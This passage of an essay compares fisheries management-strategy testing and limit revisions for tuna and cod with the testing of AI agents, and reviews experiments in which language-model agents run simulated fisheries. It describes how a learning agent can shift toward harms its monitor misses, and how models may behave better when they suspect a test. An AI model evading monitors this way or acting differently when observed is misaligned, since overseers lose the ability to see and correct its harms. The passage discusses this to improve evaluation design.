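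This is the best evidence that a simulation-tested rule can work on a badly depleted stock. It doesn't prove that the rule caused the recovery, since there is no second stock under the old system to compare it with, and a few good spawning years could have helped. CCSBT estimates that fleets are fishing at about 55 per cent of the MSY rate. On Schaefer's curve, this caution reduces the long-run catch to a fifth below its maximum.

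The 3,000-tonne cap protects crews from sudden cuts, but it could be dangerous if the stock declined quickly. Halving the new quota would take four decisions, and the last cut would take effect nine years after the first. Simulations can show how often such a slow response is harmful, but only in the scenarios they include, so people need a way to override the procedure.

### New England groundfish and a hidden bias

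The tuna recovered under a procedure whose data were good enough. Off New England, most groundfish assessments that use a full population model have a retrospective pattern of overestimating the stock. Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, tested four rules with deliberately wrong assessments:

- The ramp fishes at 75 per cent of FMSY and reduces the rate when spawning biomass falls below half of its MSY level.
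- The P* rule sets its buffer from the uncertainty and the stock's condition.
- The step rule fishes at 75 per cent of FMSY, or 70 per cent when the stock is low.
- The constrained ramp follows the ramp but limits the yearly change in catch to 20 per cent.

The simulations covered depleted Gulf of Maine cod and healthy Georges Bank haddock, mostly from 2019 to 2040, with 1,000 runs per scenario. In one cod scenario, natural mortality had already doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but the assessment still used 0.2. In another, warming reduced the number of young cod. For haddock, the share of the stock caught by the survey gradually fell by half.

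| What the assessment missed | Retrospective pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cod) | No | All four rules rebuilt the stock within about ten years |
| Doubled natural deaths (cod) | Yes | Overfishing under every rule, and no lasting recovery |
| Fewer young in warmer water (cod) | No | The stock recovered, then fell below target again under three rules |
| A less effective survey (haddock) | No | The stock seemed smaller than it was, and catches were slightly lower |

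The error in the assessment affected the stock's long-term condition more than the choice of rule did. When the cod assessment missed both changes, no rule rebuilt the stock. Overfishing occurred throughout under the step rule. It began after about six years under the ramp and P* rules, and after twelve under the constrained ramp.

Mazur and colleagues then applied the usual correction in the combined case, whenever Mohn's rho for spawning biomass was above 0.15 or below −0.15. The stock was larger and there was less overfishing, which supports making the correction when the cause of a pattern is unknown. But the fleet caught less, and the assessment was about as inaccurate as before.

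Mohn's rho also did not reliably indicate the size of the error, or even its direction. By the final years of the combined case without the adjustment, the assessment was underestimating the cod stock, but Mohn's rho was still positive, as it would be for an overestimate. In such years the correction lowers an estimate that is already too low. Two of the three hidden changes produced no retrospective pattern, so the absence of a pattern is weak evidence that an assessment is right.

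Annual assessments led to less overfishing in the long run than assessments every two years. The constrained ramp did not always give the steadiest catches, because a 20 per cent change is a large tonnage once the catch has grown. Mazur and colleagues assumed that crews catch exactly their quota, so real overfishing could be worse. They did not call the study a full MSE or name a best rule, because nobody had ranked the fishery's objectives.

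### A tested rule and a cod stock that did not recover

The rebuilding plan for the cod stock off southern Newfoundland, which managers call 3Ps after its fishing area, includes a procedure that was tested in simulation. Government scientists gave a briefing on the stock on 6 November 2026. Fagan (2026), in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, reports that preliminary data put the stock at some of its lowest levels ever, with no sign of recovery. The main data on spawning biomass were unavailable for 2026. The scientists planned to review the rebuilding plan.

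This result shows that passing a simulation does not guarantee recovery. A procedure's predictions depend on how many young fish the operating models assume will survive. The result alone does not show that the procedure chose the wrong catches, because the stock might have failed to recover under any rule, as the simulated New England cod did when natural deaths and warming both hindered recovery.

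### When reality leaves the tested range

A well-designed procedure says when people should stop relying on it. This part is the exceptional circumstances clause. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* requires the scientific committee to check every year whether the stock, the fishery or the data have moved outside what the simulations covered. Examples include:

- an estimate of young fish or a catch rate outside the range that contained 95 per cent of the simulated values
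- new knowledge that would noticeably change the operating models
- missing data that prevent the procedure from calculating a quota

The committee must also consider whether recent catches have exceeded the recommended quotas. Every three years, it compares a full stock assessment with the simulated stocks.

If the committee finds exceptional circumstances, it judges how serious they are and advises the member countries, which decide what to do. The clause is not meant for "tinkering" with a quota that someone dislikes. When the danger is that the quota is too high, the procedure's figure becomes a maximum, and the quota must fall by at least a percentage that an urgent new assessment determines. People therefore intervene under rules they agreed on before they knew who would lose from the decision.

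The committee doesn't change the quota every time an indicator falls outside its range. With three independent indicators, at least one would fall outside its 95 per cent range by chance in about one year out of seven, and the chance of this happening at least once in six years is 60 per cent. In 2012 an aerial survey found so few young tuna that the result was on the edge of the tested range. The committee called for more analysis but didn't change the quota, because the Bali Procedure had coped with low numbers of young tuna in simulation.

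In 2026 the exceptional number was a very high catch rate for 2025. The committee considered the risk low and kept its advice. A high catch rate can hide a decline, as it did with northern cod, but that seems unlikely here because most of the other tuna indicators were also positive.

The clause detects a sudden break much better than a slow drift. If the tested range for an index runs from half to double its expected value, a stock that shrinks by 5 per cent a year relative to the forecast will take more than 13 years to fall below that range. The regular stock assessments might reveal the drift sooner, but only if they do not contain the same error.

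### Objections to simulation testing

Operating models can all omit the same problem, especially when the same people build them from the same data. For example, if Mazur and colleagues had simulated cod only with a correct assessment, all four rules would have looked capable of rebuilding the stock.

Punt and colleagues suggest making the range of simulated worlds wide enough that later data generally narrow it. If new data keep widening it, the original range was too narrow. They also recommend checking that simulated assessments err about as much as real ones have in the past. These checks guard against overconfidence about familiar kinds of error, but they can miss a kind that nobody has thought of. Punt and colleagues accept that a badly conducted MSE is likely to be less useful than a traditional best assessment with case-by-case advice. One danger is that managers may trust a weak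 test because it comes with so many numbers.

Time and money are also serious obstacles. The whale procedure took more than eight years to develop and the first tuna procedure about nine, and the CCSBT allows two to three years to develop a replacement. A procedure also needs a continuing supply of data. Norway skipped the final catch-up year of its latest whale survey, partly because of budget cuts, and the CCSBT's 2027 review will consider whether it can save money by surveying less. A cheaper survey may well be worthwhile, but scientists would then need to retest the procedure, because they tested it with better data. The whale trials favoured a simple model, which is encouraging for poorer fisheries. Scientists can also test general rules that many similar stocks could use.

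The people who choose the objectives may have a stake in the result. The IWC's scientists offered three versions of their algorithm, all of which they considered precautionary. These would let a stock settle at 60, 66 or 72 per cent of its carrying capacity in the long run. The commission chose 72 per cent, but Norway now uses 60. In MFRI's *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata* (2026), the advice from Iceland's marine research institute, the algorithm allows a quota of 134 whales at 60 per cent and 86 at 72 per cent.

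Simulation cannot determine which of these is right, because that depends on how much people value whales compared with whaling. Punt and colleagues want managers and interested groups to choose the objectives and propose procedures, while scientists decide the scientific questions. But if the fleet is the only interested group that takes part, the process may favour a procedure that suits it. MSE at least quantifies the choice, so outsiders can see that the lower target allows 48 more whales.

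### The same test for a learning AI system

By analogy, developers would test a learning AI system together with everything that corrects it. For a coding agent, they would test the agent together with the monitor that checks for harmful actions and the rule for updating what the agent may do.

| Part of the test | Fishery | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth | The size and biology of the stock | Which actions cause serious harm |
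| Misleading data | Biased or late surveys | Reviews that miss bugs, harm that surfaces weeks later |
| Whole procedure | Data, assessment and harvest rule | Learner, monitor and update rule |
| Imperfect implementation | Catches above the quota | Users who approve everything or turn the monitor off |
| Scores | Catch, risk and stability | Tasks finished, serious harm and stable permissions |

The parts have to be tested together because parts that pass separate tests can still fail in combination. The permission rule in the previous section would pass if errors were reported immediately, and a monitor that finds every error within 30 days might pass too. Together, they would let the agent stop asking for permission within days, when its errors could go undetected for up to 30.

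Learning can also make a good monitor useless. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions a month and the monitor catches 90, so a test on this agent would give the monitor a score of 90 per cent. The update rule then trains the agent out of the kinds of action the monitor catches, leaving ten harmful actions a month, all of a kind the monitor misses. The agent is safer, but the monitor now reports no harm. If the developers respond by giving the agent 20 times as much work, it will take 200 harmful actions a month, twice as many as at the start, and the monitor will still report none.

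Developers would therefore build simulated worlds to mislead the system, as the whaling scientists did. In one, reviewers might always approve a subtle bug, and in another, a familiar command might suddenly become destructive. The simulation would record the true harm, but the learner, the monitor and the update rule would receive only the reports they would get in real use. Developers should also keep some of these worlds out of the design process, because a system adjusted until it passes every known trial may have learned only those trials.

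AI developers have some advantages over fisheries scientists. They can run the actual learner instead of a model of it, and they can compare simulated mistakes with records from real use. But they need simulated users, and if the same language model plays both the agent and its reviewers, the reviewers may overlook exactly the mistakes the agent makes. Current AI models also often suspect that they are being tested, so a system might behave better in the simulation than in real use.

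The exceptional circumstances clause is easier to apply to AI systems. Before release, developers could record the range of approval rates, error reports and requests for permission seen in the simulations, and agree on what to do if real figures fall outside it. Unusually good figures should also trigger a check. In the example above, the warning sign would be a sudden drop to zero in the monitor's reports.

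## What happens when the limit itself is revised?

A rule can pass its tests and still depend on a limit that later evidence shows to be wrong. Canada has faced this problem with northern cod, the stock that collapsed in 1992. Between 2021 and 2026, the official estimate of the stock went from about half its limit to more than twice its limit, mostly because the limit was lowered.

### From critical to healthy in five years

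Northern cod reached its lowest recorded spawning biomass in 1995. Fishing continued in most years of the moratorium. Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website from fisheries researchers at the University of Washington, reports that pressure from the fishers' union led to a limited fishery from 1998 to 2002. Fishing mortality was between 0.15 and 0.35, and catches in some years probably slowed the recovery.

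In 2010, the Canadian government set the limit for northern cod at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, because the smaller stock since then had produced few young fish (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Evaluation of the biomass limit reference point for Northern Cod*, 2019). Scientists said at the time that they should re-evaluate the limit when they had more data. A Canadian stock is in the critical zone below its limit, the cautious zone between the limit and a higher line called the upper stock reference, and the healthy zone above that line.

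The stock grew while this limit was in place. A speaker in Parliament, quoted by openparliament.ca (2014), put it at 18 per cent of the limit, up from 2 per cent about a decade earlier. By 2021 it had reached 411,000 tonnes, or 52 per cent of the limit, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2022/041* (2022). The limit was therefore about 790,000 tonnes.

In October 2023 a scientific review replaced this limit with 40 per cent of BMSY. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reports that the review's new model put the 2021 stock at 368,000 tonnes, slightly less than the old model's estimate. But the new limit was about 317,000 tonnes, so the stock was above it. The reviewers wrote that the change came from lowering the limit and not from finding more cod.

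The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Scientists had just estimated a 42 per cent chance that the stock would be below even the new limit by 2027 if nobody fished, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024). The authorised catch raised that chance to about 50 per cent. National Fisherman reports that the department had advised keeping the moratorium, while political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". According to a CBC report that Saving Seafood republished, the department also told the minister that lifting the moratorium would comply with the Fisheries Act.

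In 2025 the quota rose to 38,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) describes the stock's 73 per cent chance of staying above the critical zone as high, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of falling into it. That September, managers set the lower boundary of the healthy zone at 80 per cent of BMSY. In June 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was healthy for the first time since the moratorium and that the quota would rise to 59,000 tonnes.

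Each limit in the table, in tonnes, is the estimate of spawning biomass divided by its published ratio. The last two rows come from two Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

| Source of estimate | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Biomass ÷ limit |
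|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 assessment | 411,000 | 790,000 | 0.52 |
| 2023 review, for 2021 | 368,000 | 317,000 | 1.16 |
| 2024 assessment | 342,000 | 276,000 | 1.24 |
| 2025 assessment | 524,000 | 259,000 | 2.02 |
| 2026 assessment | 542,000 | 238,000 | 2.28 |

The ratio of biomass to the limit rises 4.4-fold from the first row to the last. Biomass grew by a factor of 1.3 and the limit shrank by a factor of 3.3, so the lower limit accounts for about four fifths of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The 2026 stock would be at 69 per cent of the old limit, and so still in the critical zone if that limit applied.

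### Why scientists lowered the limit

There were good reasons to reconsider the 1980s average. It was based on smaller stocks having produced few young. Since 2015, however, a stock well below the old limit has produced about 80 per cent as many young fish as it did on average before the collapse. The new model also goes back to 1954 instead of 1983 and includes surveys of juvenile cod, which allowed scientists to estimate how the number of young depends on the number of spawners. It uses data on capelin, which cod eat, to help explain natural deaths.

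The review had several ways to turn this into a limit. One was the spawning biomass that produces half the greatest possible number of young. The model describes the number of young, R, from a spawning biomass S with a levelling curve:

R = αS / (1 + βS)

Here α sets how many young each tonne of spawners produces when spawners are few, and β sets how soon crowding reduces that number. R levels off at α/β and reaches half that level when S = 1/β. This limit depends only on the production of young fish. The reviewers preferred 40 per cent of BMSY because it also accounts for how long the fish live and how much they grow.

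That makes BMSY more complete but also less stable. Regular (2025), who leads the department's scientific team for this stock, recommended a limit based on young fish instead in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*. To calculate BMSY, scientists need averages for natural deaths, weight at each age, age at maturity and the sizes of fish that crews catch. All of these have changed since 1954, and in one version of the model, the choice of years to average moved BMSY by about a million tonnes. A limit set at 40 per cent of BMSY would then move by about 400,000 tonnes, which is more than the entire present limit. Different assumptions about natural deaths moved the BMSY limit by a further 260,000 tonnes, but the limit based on young fish by only 48,000.

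Official guidance did not settle which years to use, because one document calls for years that reflect prevailing conditions and another for the longest possible series. The review used the whole series, which at least avoided basing the limit only on the poor years since the collapse.

Schaefer's equation shows how more natural deaths can make a stock look healthier. Suppose an extra share m of the fish now dies each year. The surplus becomes

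rB(1 − B/K) − mB

and its peak moves to

BMSY = K/2 × (1 − m/r)

For the 1,000-tonne stock with r = 0.4, an m of 0.1 lowers BMSY from 500 tonnes to 375, so a limit at 40 per cent of BMSY falls from 200 tonnes to 150. If the stock is at 180 tonnes, it goes from below the limit to 20 per cent above it, even though its surplus drops from 59 tonnes a year to 41.

The same change lowers FMSY from 0.2 to 0.15, so a complete revision would also call for a lower fishing rate. Northern cod has no such offset, because the department has not defined a maximum fishing rate for the stock.

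In 2024 the department's scientists warned that rising natural deaths would make the stock's status look better even if the amount of fish stayed the same. In 2026 they wrote that the stock's perceived status had tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

### The tags that stopped coming back

The estimate of the stock has also been unstable. Scientists tag cod and use the share of tags that crews return to estimate fishing mortality. Suppose crews catch 4 per cent of the stock, including 40 of 1,000 tagged fish, but return only 20 tags. Scientists who assume that every tag is returned will conclude that crews caught 2 per cent of the stock, and from the same catch they will estimate the stock at twice its true size.

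Something like this may have happened to northern cod. The reported catch rose from 15,705 tonnes in 2024 to 28,245 in 2025, but tag returns did not rise with it. The tags therefore implied less fishing than the catches and surveys did, and scientists had to revise their earlier estimates with each new year of data. For the 2026 assessment, they removed all tagging data from 2020 onwards as an interim measure, which stabilised the estimates.

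Scientists do not know why tag returns fell. Crews may be reporting fewer tags, or scientists may have tagged too few fish in the north, where cod seem to be increasing. The surveys may also be missing more cod than before, if more now spend the winter inshore, outside the survey area. Removing one of two conflicting data sets makes a model consistent whether or not the removed data were wrong.

There is little sign that scientists dropped the tags to get a convenient answer, since the new estimates for earlier years were lower. The 2024 assessment put the 2022 spawning stock at 462,000 tonnes, the 2025 assessment at 541,000, and the 2026 assessment at 284,000. But the lower figure for 2022 makes the stock appear to have grown more. Within the 2026 assessment, it nearly doubled in four years, from 284,000 tonnes to 542,000. If the 2025 assessment was right about 2022, the stock has barely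 grown since then. Comparing years within one assessment is the better method, but a doubling that depends on an unexplained conflict in the data is weak support for a much larger quota.

The decision also left scientists without an estimate of the recreational catch after 2019. Their earlier estimates, based on tags, averaged 1,921 tonnes a year from 2006 to 2019. In 2026 the government expanded recreational fishing to seven days a week.

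### Has the stock recovered?

The conservation charity Oceana Canada argues in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that "the classification has changed more than the underlying reality in the water". In *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod*, it also objects that the government abandoned the stock's rebuilding plan when it lowered the limit. Canadian law requires such a plan only for a stock at or below its limit, as the Northern Cod Working Group (2023) noted a month after the review.

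Oceans North, another conservation group, accepted part of the revision. Its fisheries adviser attended the 2023 review, and in the group's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) she supported updating models as data come in. But the group objected to the threshold for a healthy stock that managers set two years later. Its *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that this threshold was 270,000 tonnes below the old limit, so a stock could count as healthy at a size that had recently counted as critical.

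Scientists set the limit, while fishery managers set the upper reference after consulting the industry and others. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach* allows social and economic factors to influence the upper reference, provided that it still helps managers keep the stock away from the limit. Any such line involves a value judgement. In 2026 northern cod was at about 91 per cent of BMSY, which Canada classes as healthy. But NAFO, the international body for fisheries in the north-west Atlantic, notes that a scheme common among tuna commissions treats BMSY itself as a limit.

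Defenders reply that the old limit had become unreachable. Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in climate and ocean conditions had made the stock less productive even without fishing, and that managers agreed the rebuilding target was no longer attainable. Carey Bonnell, an executive at a fishing company, pointed out that scientists assess the stock every year, so managers can quickly change course. If Rice is right, the stock could not have returned to its 1980s level, and waiting for it to do so would have kept the fishery closed indefinitely.

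Recent figures support the defenders on some points. Fishing mortality in 2025 was only about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for natural mortality. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In 2025 scientists estimated a 70 per cent chance that the stock would shrink within a year if crews caught about 42,600 tonnes. The authorised catch was close to that, and the 2026 assessment shows the stock growing by a fifth.

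The projections for the new quota are fairly reassuring too. The closest scenario assumes a yearly catch of 64,301 tonnes from all sources:

| Outcome by 2029 | No fishing | 42,867 tonnes a year | 64,301 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock smaller than in 2026 | 21% | 36% | 44% |
| Stock in the critical zone | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Stock in the healthy zone | 79% | 68% | 60% |

These risks are calculated on the assumption that capelin stay near their recent highs, with the critical zone defined by the new limit. The low fishing mortality also dates from before the latest quota increase. If crews catch the whole quota, they will take about twice the reported catch of 2025. The government puts the total harvest rate at 12 per cent, a little above the 10 per cent that Rose and colleagues thought sustainable for this stock.

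Oceans North (2026) had asked for total catches to stay at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. This was a reasonable compromise, because it accepted the new limit without immediately raising catches as far as it allowed. The evidence justified replacing the old limit, but it gave much less support for more than tripling the quota in two years while the stock estimate was still changing so much.

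### Why managers fish below their own limits

Canada had allowed fishing for northern cod for years while the stock was in the critical zone. In 2013 it raised each licensed fisher's allocation by a third, although the stock had been at only 12 per cent of its limit the year before.

Pentz and Klenk (2022), in *Why do fisheries management institutions circumvent precautionary guidelines?*, used this stock to study why managers depart from their own guidelines. They found three sources of disagreement: whether the data behind the limit were accurate and appropriate, how to measure the risk of fishing, and what kind of knowledge a precautionary policy should rest on. They concluded that quotas above the guidelines are best explained by interested groups changing how decision-makers gauge the risk.

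In the cod debate, a scientist for the fishers' union argued in FFAW's *Northern Cod Update Shows Growth, Lacks Information on Mortality* that the old limit should have taken account of a longer period. Conservation groups compare the stock with its past size, while the industry stresses how little of it crews now catch. Both figures can be correct. A later paper, *Institutionalizing co‐production diplomacy* (Klenk, Pentz and Mandrak, 2025), links the kinds of knowledge people prefer to their interests. That is a reason to be cautious about arguments from anyone who gains from a revision, but it does not make those arguments wrong. In this case, the union and the scientists both wanted a longer data series.

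### Correcting a limit or excusing a breach

Anyone who learns a limit from experience has to be willing to change it. Otherwise, they will keep restricting themselves needlessly if the limit is too strict, or keep exceeding what is safe if it is too loose. But changing the limit is also the easiest way to end a breach, since it requires no change in behaviour. A revision made for that reason can use the same data, and even the same model, as one made to correct a mistaken limit.

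Honest revisions can also add up to a bias. Suppose scientists make five unbiased estimates of a minimum biomass, with independent errors and a σ of 0.2, and managers adopt a new figure only when it is lower than the current one. The final figure will typically be about a fifth too low.

The limit for northern cod has fallen with every update since 2023. Each figure came from the same model with more data or a changed set of data, so managers were not picking the lowest of several independent estimates. If conditions improve, with natural deaths staying low and the fish growing faster, BMSY should eventually rise, and the limit with it. That would be a better test, because a government that had welcomed the lower limit would have to accept a higher one, possibly with a smaller quota.

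Whether a limit should be lowered also depends on why productivity declined. If the sea has changed permanently for reasons unrelated to fishing, a lower limit may be accurate. If fishing caused the decline, or if the decline is temporary, lowering the limit may prevent the stock from recovering. In the model for northern cod, capelin supply accounts for most natural deaths since 2010, but scientists still cannot fully explain the large changes or rule out that some deaths recorded as natural were unreported catches.

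### When an AI update changes everything at once

The 2023 review could separate the effect of the new limit from that of the new model because the old and new models had both estimated the same stock in the same year. AI developers can easily lose this comparison, because one release may change how the system behaves, how they measure its mistakes and how many mistakes they allow. In Hedwig, the coding agent that learns when to ask permission, every update to the classifier changes both the measurement and the permission.

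Suppose developers hold back a coding agent because it fails 4 per cent of its safety tests and their limit is 3 per cent. They then build a new agent and a new set of tests, and they tighten the limit to 2 per cent. The new agent fails 1.5 per cent of the new tests, so it passes. Running both agents on both sets of tests might give these failure rates:

| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 4% | 1.2% |
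| New agent | 5% | 1.5% |

The new agent performs a quarter worse than the old one on both sets of tests. The old agent would also have passed the new tests, so the new limit is looser even though its number is lower. If the same ratio holds throughout, 2 per cent on the new tests corresponds to about 6.7 per cent on the old ones. Developers can make this comparison with little effort if they keep the old agent and the old tests.

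AI companies also revise the thresholds in their published safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, and rated each one low, medium, high or critical. In the revision, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion. It explained that the framework should focus on severe risks that were measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

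The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. The reasoning resembles Rice's argument about cod, since a strict limit achieves less if conditions outside the actor's control have changed. But Canadian quotas do not affect conditions in the Labrador Sea, while an AI company's decisions can influence its competitors. If several companies adopt the same clause, each one that relaxes its requirements could give the others a reason to relax theirs.

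Critics objected to the revision and to how OpenAI presented it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni called the change on persuasion a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes.

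When OpenAI changed how it treated persuasion, it was deciding which harms belonged under its strictest rules, not responding to evidence that its models had become less persuasive. Canadian managers made a similar decision about where "healthy" should begin. But in Canada, scientists set the lower limit separately and publish the figures that critics use against the government. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Adler could find the missing item only because OpenAI had published both versions of the framework.

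## How do AI agents behave near limits they must discover?

Several research groups have given language models a simulated fishery to run. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, GovSim. Five agents, normally copies of one model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne ceiling. The run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the fishery collapses, meaning fewer than 5 tonnes remain.

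If the stock is S tonnes and the group catches C, the stock next month is 2(S − C), up to the ceiling. It holds steady or grows as long as

2(S − C) ≥ S, which means C ≤ S/2

A full lake can therefore supply 50 tonnes a month, or 10 for each fisher. Over a year, each can catch 120 tonnes.

Mistakes show up much faster than in a real fishery. If each fisher takes 11 tonnes, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. The 110-tonne quota in the earlier example was also 10 per cent too high, but took almost 40 years to destroy the stock.

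### The 2024 results and a replication

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two mathematically identical settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Most of the smaller models emptied the lake in the first month.

In the fishery alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all five of their runs. GPT-4-turbo caught 109 of a possible 120 tonnes per fisher, while GPT-4o caught only 71. GPT-4o gave up about two fifths of the possible catch by being too cautious, although it could have calculated the limit exactly.

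Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. In a separate test, they asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own. Scores on this test explained 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' fisheries survived. The stronger models also overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk to each other.

Survival time rose by an average of four months when the agents' memory included a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody acted alike. But the sentence also states the limit, so the result may show only that the agents had failed to calculate it.

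*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with eight of the original models, and each passed or failed as before. However, it ran each model only three times. A model that survives all three runs could still have a true survival rate of 40 per cent, and even one that survives five out of five could have a rate of 55 per cent.

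Among the newer models tested, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119 of the possible 120 tonnes. GPT-4o-mini destroyed its fishery in the first month, but caught the full 120 tonnes when told the limit. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut back after the others objected, and the fishery survived. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the first month's catch destroyed the fishery before discussion could help.

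Wording changed the results too. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear, but kept the mathematics the same. Runs with Llama-2-13B lasted one month in the fishing version and all 12 in the rubbish version. A pass in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, even when the limit is identical.

How developers ask a model to reason can also matter. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion among the agents. Agents that tried to predict one another's choices collected a total of 207 units. Agents that instead worked out from the shared situation how to divide the resource, and which part was theirs, collected 400.

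### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the limit fall during the run. Each of the five agents needed 7 tonnes of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. In half the runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the fishery and vote on them. A law could cap catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

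Rehm tested eight models, running each one five times per condition. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expels someone.

| Final capacity (tonnes) | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

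Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful but made almost no difference when capacity fell. The apparent benefit is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Yet the group could have survived the fall in capacity to 65 tonnes. Capacity drops by at most 15 tonnes a round, so the sustainable catches over 12 rounds are 50, 42.5, 35 and then nine of 32.5 tonnes, which total 420 tonnes, exactly what five agents need. To survive, the agents had to save the early surplus, but they caught more than the sustainable amount in more than half of the rounds.

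A collapse is evidence of bad management only if it could have been avoided. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests agents on a shared energy resource and calculates whether a single planner could have sustained it under the same conditions. Rehm cites the study as evidence that agents draw down a shared reserve like impatient optimisers.

At a capacity of 56 tonnes, the 12 catches total 379.5 tonnes, which is enough for four agents but 40.5 tonnes short of what five need. Agents often proposed laws that would expel someone, but laws whose preview named the victim passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. In a controlled replay of one vote, a law passed 8 per cent of the time when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Fishery managers rely on a similar effect when they agree on a harvest rule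 before anyone knows whose catch it will cut.

A buffer helped, but less than it could have. Rehm gave some groups a treasury of 100 tonnes, more than twice the shortfall, and the success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Most of these groups still failed because the agents had to vote to distribute the treasury, and they overfished about as often as before. Letting the models reason at greater length also raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, mainly because they proposed and passed more expulsions.

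### Fisheries with a hidden growth rate

GovSim's instructions state the capacity and the doubling rule, and include a worked example. Rehm's agents also know the doubling rule and can see the current capacity. Agents in both tests can therefore calculate the limit, so a failure shows poor arithmetic, planning or cooperation and reveals little about how agents discover a limit.

| Test | What agents are told | What they must infer |
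|---|---|---|
| GovSim and its replication | Stock, capacity and doubling rule | Nothing, since the limit is half the stock |
| Rehm | The same, with the current capacity | How far capacity will fall |
| Gupta and colleagues | Stock and results of past choices | How harvesting affects later payoffs |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Stock, capacity, trend and low-stock warnings | The growth rate |

The tests in the last two rows are more relevant to the question. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the agents no formula linking their actions to their payoffs. The stock follows a stepwise version of Schaefer's equation. Agents choose how hard to fish, see how others fared, can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and vote on a shared harvesting norm.

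Gupta and colleagues found that some models sustained the resource consistently better than others, and that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation. But both mechanisms can fail near a hidden limit. The agent that overfishes has the highest payoff until the stock declines, so copying the most successful agent can spread overfishing. Punishment enforces the harvest level the group voted for, which may itself be too high.

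The simulation is also easier than a real fishery in one respect. The catch is the product of effort, stock and a constant, so the catch per unit of effort falls in proportion to the stock, and catch rates cannot be misleading as they were for northern cod.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, use a lake with a capacity of 3,000 fish and a growth rate of 0.3 a round, but do not tell the agents either figure. Schaefer's formula, rK/4, gives a maximum sustainable catch of 225 fish a round, or about 11 per agent in a group of 20, although each agent may take up to 100.

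Suppose four agents take 100 each. The stock falls to 2,600 and grows back to 2,704. An agent that guessed the right equation could then solve for r:

104 = r × 2,600 × (1 − 2,600/3,000), so r = 0.3

One harvest is enough because the fish counts contain no error. If the agents instead kept taking 400 fish a round, the first low-stock warning would come after nine harvests, and the fishery would collapse on the 13th. Even here, discovering the limit is much easier than it was for the managers of northern cod.

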